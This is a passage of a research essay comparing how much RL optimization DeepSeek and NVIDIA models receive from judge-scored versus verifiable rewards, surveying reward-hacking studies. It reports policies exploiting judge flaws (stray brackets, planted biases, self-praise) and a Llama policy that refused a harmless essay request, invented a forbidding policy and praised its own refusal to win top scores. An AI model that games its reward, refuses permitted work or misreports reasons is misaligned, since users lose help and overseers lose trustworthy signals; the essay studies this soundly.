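This is good evidence about DeepSeek's motive, and it favors the weak-signal view of why the budget was small. It is weaker evidence about how longer training would have affected the model's conduct. Codeforces measures programming, which the helpfulness judge was never meant to score. A drop in the Codeforces score shows that the run damaged a skill, but not whether the model's answers to ordinary users were getting better or worse.

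The fall may also have a different cause. NVIDIA found that training on a single environment (one type of task with its own scoring method) led to severe regressions on other benchmarks, while training on all environments at once gave stable gains. A policy that spends many steps on helpfulness might lose programming skill just because too little of the training rewards programming. The judge's errors could make this worse, but a perfect judge might not prevent it. Separating the two causes would require holding the mix of tasks constant and changing only the judge.

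DeepSeek said it used no learned judges for reasoning tasks partly because of their errors and partly because retraining a reward model takes a lot of compute and complicates the training process. By Gao and colleagues' calculation, refreshing the judge during a run could justify a much larger optimization budget. A developer may know this and still decide that refreshing the judge isn't worth the added compute and complexity. In that case the demands of retraining limit the budget, and signal quality is only indirectly responsible.

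The preference phase was brief but seems to have had a large effect. Over the whole second stage, R1's score rose from 75.6 to 92.3 on ArenaHard and from 62.1 to 87.6 on AlpacaEval 2.0, two tests that use a language model to compare chat answers. The main mathematics score rose by less than two points. During R1's first stage, which had no preference rewards, the ArenaHard score had fallen from 77.0 to 73.2. Much of the later gain therefore probably came from the last 400 steps, though DeepSeek gives no scores for the model just before them.

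Those gains should be discounted because DeepSeek trained the helpfulness judge on pairs of answers that its own chat model had compared using ArenaHard's prompt format, so the judge learned to score in much the same way as the test. Still, a small budget was enough to change ordinary chat behavior considerably. This fits the view that training selects among things a model can already do, and it fits the law of Gao and colleagues, under which a tenth of the optimal budget produces about two thirds of the gain. Neither test measures honesty under pressure, so the result can't show whether this quick improvement extends beyond ordinary chat behavior.

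### Judges in the main stage

NVIDIA's more recent training is harder to divide into a verifiable part and a judge-scored part. Nemotron 3 Super, a model with 120 billion parameters, went through three stages of reinforcement learning that shaped its behavior:

| Stage | Tasks | Source of reward |
|---|---|---|
| Main stage | 21 environments, including mathematics, code, safety and chat | Programs, rubrics and a judge |
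| Software engineering | Repairing real code repositories | Tests that pass or fail |
| Human feedback | Instruction following and quality of interaction | A judge |

NVIDIA calls the first stage reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, but the label is misleading because one of the stage's environments uses a judge to score answers to complex instructions against a rubric. The judge was in use throughout the stage. *Nemotron 3 Super* presents this as a change from Nano, a smaller model in the same family. Super also kept the older arrangement of a separate judge-only stage at the end.

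The judge was much larger than the reward models used in earlier experiments. NVIDIA built it from a reasoning model with 235 billion parameters, about twice as many as the policy had, and trained it to follow written principles. The principles let NVIDIA steer the policy's behavior on subjects such as safety and the model's identity. A developer that trusts its judge more should be willing to use it for longer. NVIDIA's choices are consistent with that, but they don't test it, because the policy, the tasks and the judge all changed together.

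Super's budgets can't be compared directly with DeepSeek's, because NVIDIA's account of the reinforcement learning gives batch sizes but not step counts or the share of answers that the judge scored. Two of the 21 environments concern safety. One discourages needless refusals, and the other trains the model to resist attempts to trick it. If every environment had an equal share of each batch, safety would receive about 390 answers per step, and 525 steps would match the most answers that DeepSeek's whole preference phase could have used. The real shares may be quite different, which would change that step count.

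Reward errors were only one of NVIDIA's reasons for separating its stages. Software engineering got its own stage because those tasks run for a long time and would have held up the others, so a separate stage isn't always a sign that NVIDIA distrusted a reward.

A simple program can also score some human preferences. People dislike answers that switch between languages partway through, so DeepSeek rewarded R1 for the proportion of words in the intended language. Scores on coding tests dropped slightly, but DeepSeek kept the reward because readers prefer the result. The reward applied during both of R1's stages. A preference that a rule can capture can therefore receive as many training steps as mathematics does. Some parts of honesty, such as whether a cited paper exists, may be checkable in the same way.

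Counting would be even harder if a developer trained a separate specialist model for each skill and then trained one final model to imitate them all. The optimization for good conduct would then have happened in a model that nobody uses, as with R1's first stage. Two developers are also a small sample, and their ratios are a poor guide to how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google divide their training.

### How far verifiable training moves a model

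A large number of steps need not take a model far. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, studied how reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards changes a model's weights. They prove that if one small update moves the policy by at most $K$ nats, the change in the weights has a size of at most about

$$\sqrt{2K/\mu}$$

where μ measures how sensitive the policy's answers are to changes in the weights, taken in the least sensitive direction that the update uses. Dropping the KL penalty doesn't remove this limit. The usual cap on how much an update can change a token's probability also keeps successive policies close together, provided that the cap is tight. DeepSeek's was not. In R1's first stage it allowed a token's probability to grow to 11 times its previous value before the cap took effect.

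Like the moving reference model, this result limits how fast the policy moves. How far it moves in total also depends on whether the steps point the same way. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the distance in weight space. If all steps had the same size and direction, 26 times as many steps would produce 676 times the divergence. If their directions were random, the divergence would be about 26 times as large. If the policy had already settled, the extra steps would add almost nothing. The ratio of KL divergences therefore can't be calculated from the ratio of steps without measuring the policy.

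Zhu and colleagues also counted the weights whose stored values were unchanged after training. These made up between 36% and 92% of weights in the models trained with verifiable rewards, and between 0.6% and 19% in three models trained by imitation. In one small model trained for more than 3,000 steps on a mixture of mathematics, code, science, puzzles and instructions, 38% of weights were unchanged. Three other runs from the same starting model, each on mathematics or code alone, left 46% to 54% unchanged. The long run altered more of the model, but the difference is modest and may come from the wider range of tasks.

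Part of this stability is an effect of rounding. The usual storage format keeps so few digits that a weight between 1 and 2 can change only in steps of about 0.008, and smaller changes are lost. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent stability disappeared. Which weights changed is more informative than how many. In five runs that started from the same model but used different data and methods, the weights that changed overlapped more than chance would predict. In the part of the network that Zhu and colleagues report in detail, the overlap was 55% to 60%, against 37% to 47% expected by chance. This gives some support to the view that the starting model matters, at least for which weights training changes.

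The same method showed no clear difference between verifiable and preference training. Two Llama models trained on preferences kept the main structure of their weights, as the reasoning models had. Imitation training disturbed that structure much more. But both Llama models were trained on fixed pairs of better and worse answers, so their training could not search for a judge's errors as reinforcement learning does.

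*Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) measures changes in behavior directly, rather than through weights, by comparing a model's next-token probabilities before and after training. Its measure is a symmetric variant of KL divergence with a maximum of about 0.69. For Qwen2.5-32B on AIME, a mathematics competition for high-school students, the probabilities hardly changed at more than 98% of token positions after training with SimpleRL, and at more than 83% after training with DAPO, which uses no KL penalty.

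The few positions that did change accounted for nearly all of the improvement. In one experiment, the original model wrote the solutions, but the trained model chose the next token wherever the two disagreed strongly. For SimpleRL, replacing an average of 38 tokens per solution, or about 4%, raised accuracy from 8% to over 25%, which matched the trained model. DAPO's larger gain, from 8% to over 44%, required replacing about 280 tokens, or 8%. Conversely, when the original model chose about 5% of the tokens in the SimpleRL model's solutions, accuracy fell back to the original model's level.

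At the positions that training changed most, the trained model's top-ranked token was already among the original model's top three in over 80% of cases for DAPO and over 90% for SimpleRL. This resembles the selection account of good conduct. If verifiable training also works mostly by selection, its larger budget can't by itself explain why reasoning would go deeper. However, the original model could not have identified on its own where to make these changes, and learning this may be why training takes so many steps.

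A run that changes few tokens can still have a large KL divergence. If each of the 38 replaced tokens contributed 0.5 nats (an invented figure), the total would be 19 nats per solution, several times the 2.3 nats needed to make a habit found in one in ten solutions appear in all of them. The average would still be only about 0.02 nats per token, so the same change can look small per token and large per solution.

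The location of the changes is perhaps more revealing than their number. In the refusal training that Qi and colleagues studied, the divergence was concentrated in the first few tokens. In the mathematics solutions, it was also highest on average near the beginning, but large changes were scattered throughout. This fits Young's account, in which a position receives a training signal only while the outcome is still undecided.

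### Which counts show a large gap

DeepSeek used far fewer steps and sampled answers for preference rewards than for rule-based ones, however R1's first stage is counted. For questions about harm, the difference was probably more than a hundredfold. The strength of the penalty did not appear to differ. The gap in compute lies somewhere in between, but it can't be calculated because DeepSeek reports only a total of 41,000 GPU hours for R1, without the judges' share. For NVIDIA's model, the ratio of steps is also unknown, but it may be much smaller because the judge was used throughout the main stage.

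No one has shown a large gap in KL divergence. The studies of long verifiable runs found less movement than the number of steps might suggest, and the improvement in DeepSeek's chat scores suggests a few hundred judge-scored steps can change a good deal. The two kinds of training might move a model by similar amounts, each on its own prompts.

The budget argument therefore needs a more specific account of what makes a trait general. If the number of attempts matters, because a policy must meet many situations before it loses its shortcuts, then DeepSeek's figures support the premise that values get less optimization. The premise is still untested if the important measure is how far the policy moves. Developers could test it with little compute by taking saved versions of a model from just before and just after a preference phase, sampling answers to chat and mathematics prompts, and calculating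 the divergence between the versions on each set. They would then do the same for an equally long stretch of verifiable training.

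## What happens when judge-scored training runs longer

DeepSeek trained R1 with preference rewards for 400 steps, so its results can't show what a longer phase would have done. Other researchers have since trained models against judges for up to 1,200 steps while tracking quality with a measure not used in training.

A long run can succeed in three ways: the policy avoids collapse and keeps writing sensible text, its score from a gold judge rises, or the model behaves better in situations unlike those in training. A run that succeeds in one way may not succeed in the others. The budget argument depends on the third kind of success, but most published successes are of the first two kinds.

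### Ordinary judges fail within a few hundred steps

*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* describes the longest of these runs. Researchers at Meta and Yale used gpt-oss-120b, a large open model from OpenAI, as the gold judge to score answers from 0 to 9. They trained smaller judges of 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict those scores. Then they trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against the small judges for up to 1,200 steps.

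Some of the small judges gave a score without reasoning first. Most policies trained against these judges eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from them, but by the end the gold judge rated all of these policies poorly. With larger judges, the gold judge's scores peaked higher and declined later, much as Gao and colleagues' law predicts.

Rubrics don't prevent this. In *Rubric Dropout*, Qwen3-8B trained on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The gold judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded its answers to 1,000 HealthBench-Hard questions with physician-written rubrics. The gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and was lower by step 600, while the training judge's score on the same test kept climbing to 72%. In a similar run on science questions, the gold score fell by more than 21 points from a peak of 67.5%. Late in that run, the answers were mostly repeated headings and placeholder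 lists, and all of them reached the length limit.

These results partly answer the question about cautious developers. With an inexpensive judge, training can stop helping well before step 400. Beyond that point, the judge is the constraint, and more training makes things worse. But these judges were small, and a better one might support a longer run.

### What reasoning judges change

The Meta and Yale researchers also trained judges that reason before giving a score. These judges first learned to imitate the gold judge's written reasoning, then were trained with reinforcement learning to match its scores. The policies trained against them had a very different curve, with gold scores that rose slowly until somewhere between step 700 and step 1,000 and then shot up.

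The largest gains came late, after a long stretch in which a cautious developer might well have stopped training. At first sight, this strongly supports the budget argument.

The answers were terrible. One user asked for at least 350 words on which habits to change to become successful. The model, trained from Llama-3.1-8B, refused and said platform policy forbade it to write essays. It then wrote a marker suggesting the response had ended, added a note praising the refusal, and made up the text of a policy banning the request. The gold judge gave the answer a 9. The researchers read more than 100 of this model's answers and found the same strategy throughout.

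The gold judge's instructions already said to mark down any answer designed to win a high score. The researchers rewrote them several times to target this trick, without success. The trick also worked on Arena-Hard-V2, a newer version of the ArenaHard chat test, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The policy beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time in that test's creative writing category, which placed it above Gemini 2.5. The two Qwen policies didn't do as well on this test, so the effect also depends on the starting model.

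Another Llama policy trained against a judge that compared answers in pairs. It learned to expand the user's request with requirements that its own answer met, and GPT-4.1 tended to treat those requirements as the user's own.

The measurements don't show that the reasoning judges were simply more accurate. The table gives each judge's agreement with the gold judge on ordinary answers, where 100 is perfect agreement.

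| Training judge | Agreement | Gold score in a long run |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Rises, then falls |
| 14B, no reasoning, with the gold judge's rubrics | 89.7 | Rises, then falls |
| 8B, reasoning but never shown the gold judge's reasoning | 86.0 | Rises, then falls |
| 4B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 85.9 | Keeps rising |
| 8B, imitates the gold judge's reasoning | 89.3 | Keeps rising |

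Training against the judge with the highest agreement led to hacking, while training against the one with the lowest led to a rising gold score. Both successful judges were trained on the gold judge's reasoning, and the researchers conclude that such detailed supervision may be critical. They don't test a less favorable explanation. A judge that has learned to copy the gold judge's reasoning has probably copied its errors too, so both will overrate the same answers. An ordinary judge makes different errors, and the gold judge gives low scores to answers that exploit them. If so, the rising gold score mostly reflects how similar the two judges' errors are.

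Either way, the policy behaved worse while its scores from three different judges went up. It refused harmless requests and lied about why.

### How soon a policy finds a flaw

A short run might avoid a judge's errors if a policy needs time to discover them. Wang and colleagues used planted biases to measure how long discovery takes. Because they recorded the ordinary rubric score separately from the bonus for the planted feature, they could date the start of hacking to the step at which the scores with and without the bonus had diverged and the feature had become common among high-scoring answers.

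| Planted preference | Training questions | Odds ratio | Hacking starts at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | Medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | Medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Particular words | General instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A fixed format | General instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | Medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Self-praise | General instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

The odds ratio is the odds of seeing the feature in a good answer divided by the odds of seeing it in a poor one, measured over the first 60 steps, before any hacking. A ratio near or above 1 means the feature often appears in good answers, so rewarding good answers also makes the feature more common. Self-praise was more typical of poor answers, and the policy took much longer to start using it. Six runs are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern held when Wang and colleagues changed the size of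 the bonus.

Stopping at step 400 would have prevented the self-praise in both settings but none of the other four hacks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the policy would have needed more time to find the bias in the two setups where no hacking occurred.

Hacks spread at different speeds once the policy has found them. Most of the features became at least 40 percentage points more common within 100 steps, but the fixed format spread more slowly, probably because it was harder for the model to produce. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the format 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

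Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, try to predict which flaw a policy will exploit before training begins. They studied judges that compare a mathematics answer with the correct one. Such judges sometimes accept nonsense, such as a single curly bracket or the words "Thought process:" with nothing after them. For each trick, Lyu and colleagues calculated an "exposure", the number of times per training step that it should earn a reward:

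$$\text{exposure} = N \times \hat{p} \times \text{FPR}$$

Here $N$ is the number of answers per step (256 in their runs), $\hat{p}$ is the share of the starting policy's answers that use the trick, and FPR is the share of problems on which the judge accepts it. A trick that appears in 2% of answers and works on 60% of problems has an exposure of about 3. One that appears in 0.5% of answers and works on 90% of problems has an exposure of about 1.2, so the policy should exploit the first trick sooner even though the second is more reliable.

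The experiments used seven judges to train a 1.5-billion-parameter policy for 300 steps at a time, and checked the answers with a program that the policy never trained on. A trick took hold in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 the trick with the highest exposure took hold first. Predictions based only on the judge's error rate would have identified the right trick in 6 of those runs, and predictions based only on the policy's habits would have done so in 2.

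This success depends on an artificial starting point, because Lyu and colleagues had to teach the policy the tricks by fine-tuning. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers contained any of the 14 tricks they studied, and without the fine-tuning no trick took hold in 300 steps. In the main runs, a trick had earned between 234 and 804 rewards by the time it took hold. At the original model's rate, even 234 rewards would take more than 8,000 steps, assuming the judge accepted every attempt. The true figure must be lower, since each reward makes the trick more common, but the calculation still shows how a judge can look safe for hundreds of steps and fail much later.

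A more accurate judge wasn't always safer. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's real answers, compared with 93.3% for the model it was built from. But the more accurate judge accepted a lone bracket as an answer on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original model. The policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs on hard problems, but exploited the less accurate judge in only one.

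The tricks also took hold only on hard problems, those that the original model solved once or twice in eight attempts. The reason lies in how GRPO calculates advantages. In a group of eight answers, if the judge accepts a share $q$, each accepted answer gets an advantage of

$$\sqrt{\frac{7(1-q)}{8q}}$$

An answer gets an advantage of 2.47 if it is the only one the judge accepts, but only 0.54 if it is one of six. An answer that tricks the judge therefore gets a much larger advantage when few answers really succeed.

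The same should apply to conduct, though Lyu and colleagues tested only mathematics. A model needs the most training on honest behavior it rarely shows, but the prompts that call for this behavior are also where a fake success would earn the largest advantage. For example, a policy that rarely admits mistakes might be rewarded most strongly for the first answer that merely sounds like an admission.

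Predictions made from the starting policy also become less accurate as training continues. In four of the runs, the trick with the highest exposure was not the one the judge accepted most often. In three of those four, the trick the judge accepted most often had become the dominant one by step 300. Longer training seems to move a policy from the tricks it already uses toward the ones the judge accepts most often.

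### Keeping the run from collapsing

The clearest published example of a longer usable run is NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025), which trained a 7-billion-parameter policy against a reward model of the same size. Training tended to collapse early, but two changes moved the best saved version before collapse from step 350 to step 950.

The first change reduces the influence of long answers. If a batch contains one answer of 100 tokens and another of 900, averaging over all tokens gives the long answer 90% of the influence on the update. Averaging within each answer first gives each answer half. NVIDIA found that averaging within answers first limited the growth in answer length that often comes before a collapse.

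The second change limits the reward. The reward model's scores have no upper or lower bound, so a single outlier can dominate an update. NVIDIA standardized each score within its group, as GRPO does, and then applied the tanh function, which maps any number to between −1 and 1. An answer one standard deviation above the mean gets 0.76, while an answer 2.5 standard deviations above it gets only 0.99.

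All three runs in the table also had a KL penalty with β = 0.001. ArenaHard's style-controlled score corrects for features such as length.

| Method | Best step before collapse | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, style-controlled | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 | 52.6 |
| Average within each answer first | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 | 53.2 |
| The same, with limits on the reward | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 | 51.2 |

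The increase from 350 to 950 steps is impressive, but the last 400 steps achieved little. The ordinary ArenaHard score rose two points, while the style-controlled and mathematics scores fell slightly. These differences are small enough to be noise, but if they are real, the extra training mostly improved style. Limiting the reward doesn't change how the answers are ranked, so it can keep a judge's errors from ruining the run but doesn't correct them.

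A larger judge helped more. Training was stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model, even without any of these methods or a KL penalty. That test used a different policy, but NVIDIA also trained the 7-billion-parameter policy against reward models of several sizes. Training against the largest gave the policy its best style-controlled score and an AIME 2025 score about three points higher than training against the smallest. The smallest mainly made the policy's answers longer.

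NVIDIA used the 72-billion-parameter judge for its final models and trained them for about 800 steps. Each step used 128 prompts with eight answers each, for a total of about 819,000 answers, four times the most that DeepSeek's preference phase could have used. NVIDIA also generated new answers with the updated policy after every update, so training could build on earlier updates about 800 times, compared with 25 for DeepSeek.

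In a test run on the 8-billion-parameter model, the ArenaHard score rose from 70.0 to 91.0 by step 600. The score on a set of recent programming problems rose from 56.7 to 65.9, and AIME 2025 rose from 72.8 to 75.0, although the prompts included no mathematics or competitive programming. NVIDIA attributes these gains to the judge discouraging rambling and repetition, so that the model more often finished its reasoning within the length limit. Scores for following precise instructions fell. DeepSeek found that training for helpfulness damaged programming skill, but this run shows that such damage is not inevitable.

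This is the best evidence that some developers could increase their optimization budgets for judge-scored rewards. It also fits the weak-signal view, since the result depended on the better judge.

NVIDIA took its training prompts from the same data it had used to train the reward model, because unfamiliar prompts often made the training unstable or caused it to collapse. Using a judge may therefore limit the variety of situations in a run as well as its length. If values generalize only when a model practices them in many kinds of situations, 800 steps on familiar prompts may instill them less than we would expect from that many.

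### Slowing the decline in quality

Other methods try to prevent the policy from learning the judge's errors. The simplest, rubric dropout, excludes a random share of the criteria from the reward at each training step. It excludes the same criteria for all answers to a prompt so that their scores are comparable. If the policy has learned an easy way to satisfy one criterion, such as opening every answer with a tidy summary, doing so no longer reliably earns a reward.

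Many rubrics state the same requirement several times. If three criteria say nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being dropped independently, at least one remains seven times out of eight. A variant called block dropout removes similar criteria together, so the requirement disappears half the time.

In *Rubric Dropout*, dropping about half the criteria raised the average gold score over steps 400 to 600 from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions and from 28.2% to 30.1% on medical ones. The medical gain may be due to chance, because two runs of a smaller model on medical questions with the same settings had late scores about three points apart. Dropout reduced the loss from stopping late, but it barely changed the peak score or its timing, and the science score still fell by 16 points after the peak.

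Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, start from the idea that a hack is often a narrow peak in the judge's scores. A strange string of brackets may score very highly while similar answers score badly. True quality should change more gradually, so a sudden jump is probably an error. They therefore change the training objective to

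$$J(\phi) - \gamma\,\lVert \nabla J(\phi) \rVert^2$$

where $J$ is the average reward, $\phi$ stands for the policy's weights and γ sets the strength of the new term. The gradient $\nabla J$ is large where a small change in the weights would change the reward a lot. Penalizing it steers the policy toward broad plateaus, where the judge is more likely to be right.

The same idea gives a new explanation of why it helps to replace the reference model during a run, as DeepSeek did every 400 steps. Replacement does more than loosen the KL penalty, because Ackermann and colleagues found that no choice of β worked as well. They trained a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters to write summaries, and a gold judge preferred its summaries to the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with replacements and 62.2% of the time with a fixed reference model. They observed that the gradient shrinks once the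 reward stops rising and that the judge then becomes more accurate on the policy's answers, so each new stage has a better starting point. Replacements helped three of the four models they tested and made no real difference to the fourth.

Their most informative experiment used school mathematics problems. A small language model judged the answers, and a program measured the true accuracy.

| Training of the 1.5-billion-parameter policy | True accuracy |
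|---|---|
| Before training | 37.5% |
| Judge, no restraint | 1.9% |
| Judge, KL penalty | 55.5% |
| Judge, gradient penalty | 67.8% |
| Program as the reward, gradient penalty | 75.7% |

Without restraint, the training destroyed the policy's ability to solve the problems. The KL penalty prevented most of this damage, although Gao and colleagues and the Meta and Yale study had discouraging results with it. The kind of hack may explain the difference. Answers full of stray brackets add a lot of KL divergence because the reference model would almost never write them, while long or flattering answers add much less. Even with the best method, the policy trained on the judge's scores finished eight points behind one trained on a program's scores.

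Ackermann and colleagues warn that their method could favor a plateau that is broad but wrong. They know of no reward with this problem, but a judge that rewards flattery seems like a candidate. There are many ways to flatter someone, and such a judge would reward most of them, so the plateau would be broad. Errors of this kind call for a better judge, such as one corrected with expert labels, as Dandapanthula and colleagues propose.

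### Better answers are not yet better values

Only some of these experiments tested the policies on anything unlike their training, and the tests differ in how far they reach.

| Experiment | Independent measure | Furthest test from training |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning judges | Gold judge | A public chat test, whose judge the policy also deceived |
| Planted biases | Clean rubric score | Tests of chat and writing |
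| Tricks in mathematics | Program | None; new problems of the same kind |
| NVIDIA's 72B judge | Public tests | Mathematics and programming |
| Rubric dropout | Gold judge | New questions and rubrics in the same field |
| Gradient penalty | Gold judge or program | None; new prompts of the same kind |

NVIDIA's result shows transfer to the most distant tasks, because training on general chat improved mathematics and programming. By contrast, in the planted-bias experiments, training on medical questions raised the medical score but lowered the score on a writing test from 4.5 to 4.1, even with no bias added. The dropout experiments come closest to testing whether quality peaks earlier or later in new situations than on familiar prompts, but the gold judge graded only the new questions, so the two peaks can't be compared.

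None of the six experiments was designed to measure values. They covered medical advice, science answers, summaries, general helpfulness and mathematics. NVIDIA chose its prompts partly to make the model harmless, but the tests it reports cover knowledge, chat quality, instruction following, mathematics, programming and tool use. These tests don't show whether 800 steps of training made the model harder to persuade to do something dangerous, or more likely to admit a mistake.

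The only evidence about honesty is incidental and comes from the policy that made up a rule against writing essays. More than a thousand steps of training had led it to make false claims, and the gold judge gave it top scores. A study of whether longer training makes a model more honest would have to include some facts that a program can check, such as whether a rule the model cites exists.

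## What happens when verifiable training is shortened or its signal made worse

Because judge-scored runs get harder to interpret as they get longer, researchers can also shorten reasoning training or make its scores less reliable. If a small budget makes values shallow, reasoning trained for only a few hundred steps should be shallow too. If unreliable scores are the cause, they should damage reasoning even in a run of normal length.

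### What a few hundred steps achieve

A short run can produce a very strong reasoner. In *rStar2-Agent*, Shang, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model for 510 steps, about a twentieth of R1-Zero's 10,400. It scored 80.6% on AIME 2024, compared with 77.9% for R1-Zero, which is almost 50 times as large. The reinforcement learning used only mathematics problems, but the model also outscored DeepSeek-V3 on graduate-level science questions and did well on tests of tool use. Outscoring another model is weaker evidence of transfer than improving on the same model's earlier score, but we still wouldn't expect these results if brief training always produced narrow skills.

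The step count probably understates how much optimization took place. Shang and colleagues removed the KL penalty so that the policy could move beyond its pretrained behavior. They also sampled extra answers at each step, kept the correct ones with the fewest tool errors, and made the problems harder as training went on. Unlike R1-Zero, the model could run Python code as it worked.

Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026), in *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, got a similar improvement without training. They wrote the first two tokens of each answer and let the base model continue. For Olmo-3-7B, the best opening was a period and a blank line followed by "Okay". It raised accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, from 42% to 78%, compared with 75% for the version trained with reinforcement learning. For Qwen3-14B, starting with "Alright," raised accuracy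 from 72% to 87%.

They then trained both models for 300 steps. The cue alone helped Olmo about as much as 100 of those steps and Qwen about as much as 50, and further training with the cue in place added little. Ordinary reinforcement learning had mostly taught the models to produce the cue themselves, with the cue's probability rising from 0.14 to 0.65 in Olmo and from 0.04 to 0.58 in Qwen. These changes require only about 0.7 and 1.2 nats by the earlier formula for a single behavior.

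The KL divergence between the base and trained models peaked in the first two tokens and stayed small afterwards. Qi and colleagues found a similar pattern in refusal training and called it shallow. Here, though, the cue at the start improved Olmo's scores on four mathematics tests and one programming test, while Qwen's cue helped only in mathematics. A change confined to the start of an answer can evidently have broad effects, so where a change occurs is a poor guide to how well it generalizes.

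The cue works because of earlier training. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning examples in a late stage of Olmo's pretraining. When Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" in that data and retrained the model, starting an answer with "Chicken" gave 37.2% accuracy on MATH-500, compared with 2.4% for the model trained on the original data. This supports the view that reinforcement learning selects among things a model can already do.

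Many of the synthetic reasoning examples used to train Olmo probably come from models that went through long reinforcement learning runs. If so, the sustained optimization took place in those models, and Olmo acquired the results by imitation. A 300-step run would then be weak evidence of how much optimization it takes to develop reasoning in the first place.

### What changed late in R1-Zero's run

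R1-Zero is a better case for studying slow learning because its base model's training data ended in July 2024, when long reasoning examples written by models were probably much rarer. *DeepSeek-R1* reports R1-Zero's accuracy on competition problems at five levels of difficulty. On the three easiest levels, accuracy quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. On the hardest level, it rose from about 55% to 90% over the run. A short run would therefore have captured most of the improvement on easy problems and missed much of it on hard ones.

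The policy's way of working also changed. Words about checking one's work, such as "verify" and "mistake", became five to seven times as common. The word "wait" was nearly absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became much more frequent after step 8,000. This appears to be what the budget argument predicts, since a useful habit took thousands of steps to emerge.

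At about step 8,200, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens, and both performance and answer length jumped. The model may have used "wait" more often because it had more room to reconsider, or only because longer answers contain more of every word. Counting uses of "wait" per thousand tokens would help check the second explanation. DeepSeek could have tested the first by doubling the limit at step 2,000 in a second run.

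Even if the extra steps were responsible, that would show only that long training can produce new habits. The budget argument also requires these late habits to help with problems of a different kind, but the competition problems were close to what R1-Zero had trained on.

### How gains grow with compute

The largest study of this relationship is *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025), which used more than 400,000 GPU hours. With a fixed model and training set, accuracy followed an S-shaped curve:

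$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

Here $C$ is compute, $R_0$ the starting accuracy, $A$ the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ the compute at which the policy has made half of the possible gain, and $B$ the steepness. If $B = 1$, the policy has made half of the gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, three quarters at three times that compute and 90% at nine times. Unlike Gao and colleagues' curve for imperfect judges, this one levels off and never falls, so a developer with a reliable checker has no reason to stop early except the price of compute.

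Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU hours of a 7,400-step run and correctly predicted the next 50,000. They also found that some methods that look best in a short run have lower ceilings than the alternatives, so a brief comparison can mislead developers about which method to scale up. Sometimes a small technical change matters more than extra training. For example, computing the model's final layer with greater numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%.

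There is much less evidence on generalization. The curves show accuracy on 1,000 problems held out from the training set. Scores on AIME 2024 also rose steadily with compute, but AIME is another set of competition mathematics problems, so the rise shows little more than that the policy did not simply memorize its training problems.

A better test of the budget argument would compare gains on nearby and distant tasks as training continues. Suppose, with invented numbers, that after 500 steps a policy has gained 20 points on problems like those in training and 5 points on very different ones, so a quarter of the gain has transferred. After 5,000 steps, the nearby gain is 30 points. If the distant gain is now 7.5 points, the share that transfers is still a quarter. If it is 15 points, half the gain now transfers, and longer training has made the skill more general, as the budget argument predicts.

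### Why some errors average out

The effect of a bad score depends on whether the policy can predict it. Let $f_+$ be the share of wrong answers that a checker accepts and $f_-$ the share of correct answers that it rejects. If these errors are random, correct answers average a score of $1 - f_-$ and wrong answers average $f_+$. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - f_+ - f_-$$

Gupta and Joshi (2026) explain in *Checking the Checkers*, a survey of 58 studies, that the strength of the training signal is proportional to $J$. The policy learns more slowly as $J$ shrinks, learns nothing when $J$ is zero, and learns the wrong thing when $J$ is negative.

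Consistent errors have a different effect from random ones. A policy might answer a hard question correctly 10% of the time, give a wrong answer containing the phrase "as verified above" another 10% of the time, and give a wrong answer without the phrase the remaining 80%. One faulty checker makes random errors, as before, and misjudges one answer in five. Another makes only one kind of error, which is to accept every answer containing the phrase. The table applies the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty.

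| Checker | Answers misjudged at the start | Correct answers after training, β = 0.1 | With a larger budget, β = 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0% | 99.96% | Over 99.99% |
| Random errors | 20% | 97.8% | 99.96% |
| Accepts the phrase | 10% | 50% | 50% |

The second checker makes half as many mistakes at the start but does far more damage. Correct answers and answers with the phrase earn the same score, so training makes both more common at the same rate, and they end up equally frequent. A larger budget again makes up for the random errors, but not for the phrase. In a real run the result could be worse, because the same phrase works on every question, while each question needs its own solution.

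### What happens when researchers corrupt the checker

Experiments mostly support this account. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 after researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of the training questions, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. Llama-3.1-8B, however, collapsed when they reversed only 30%.

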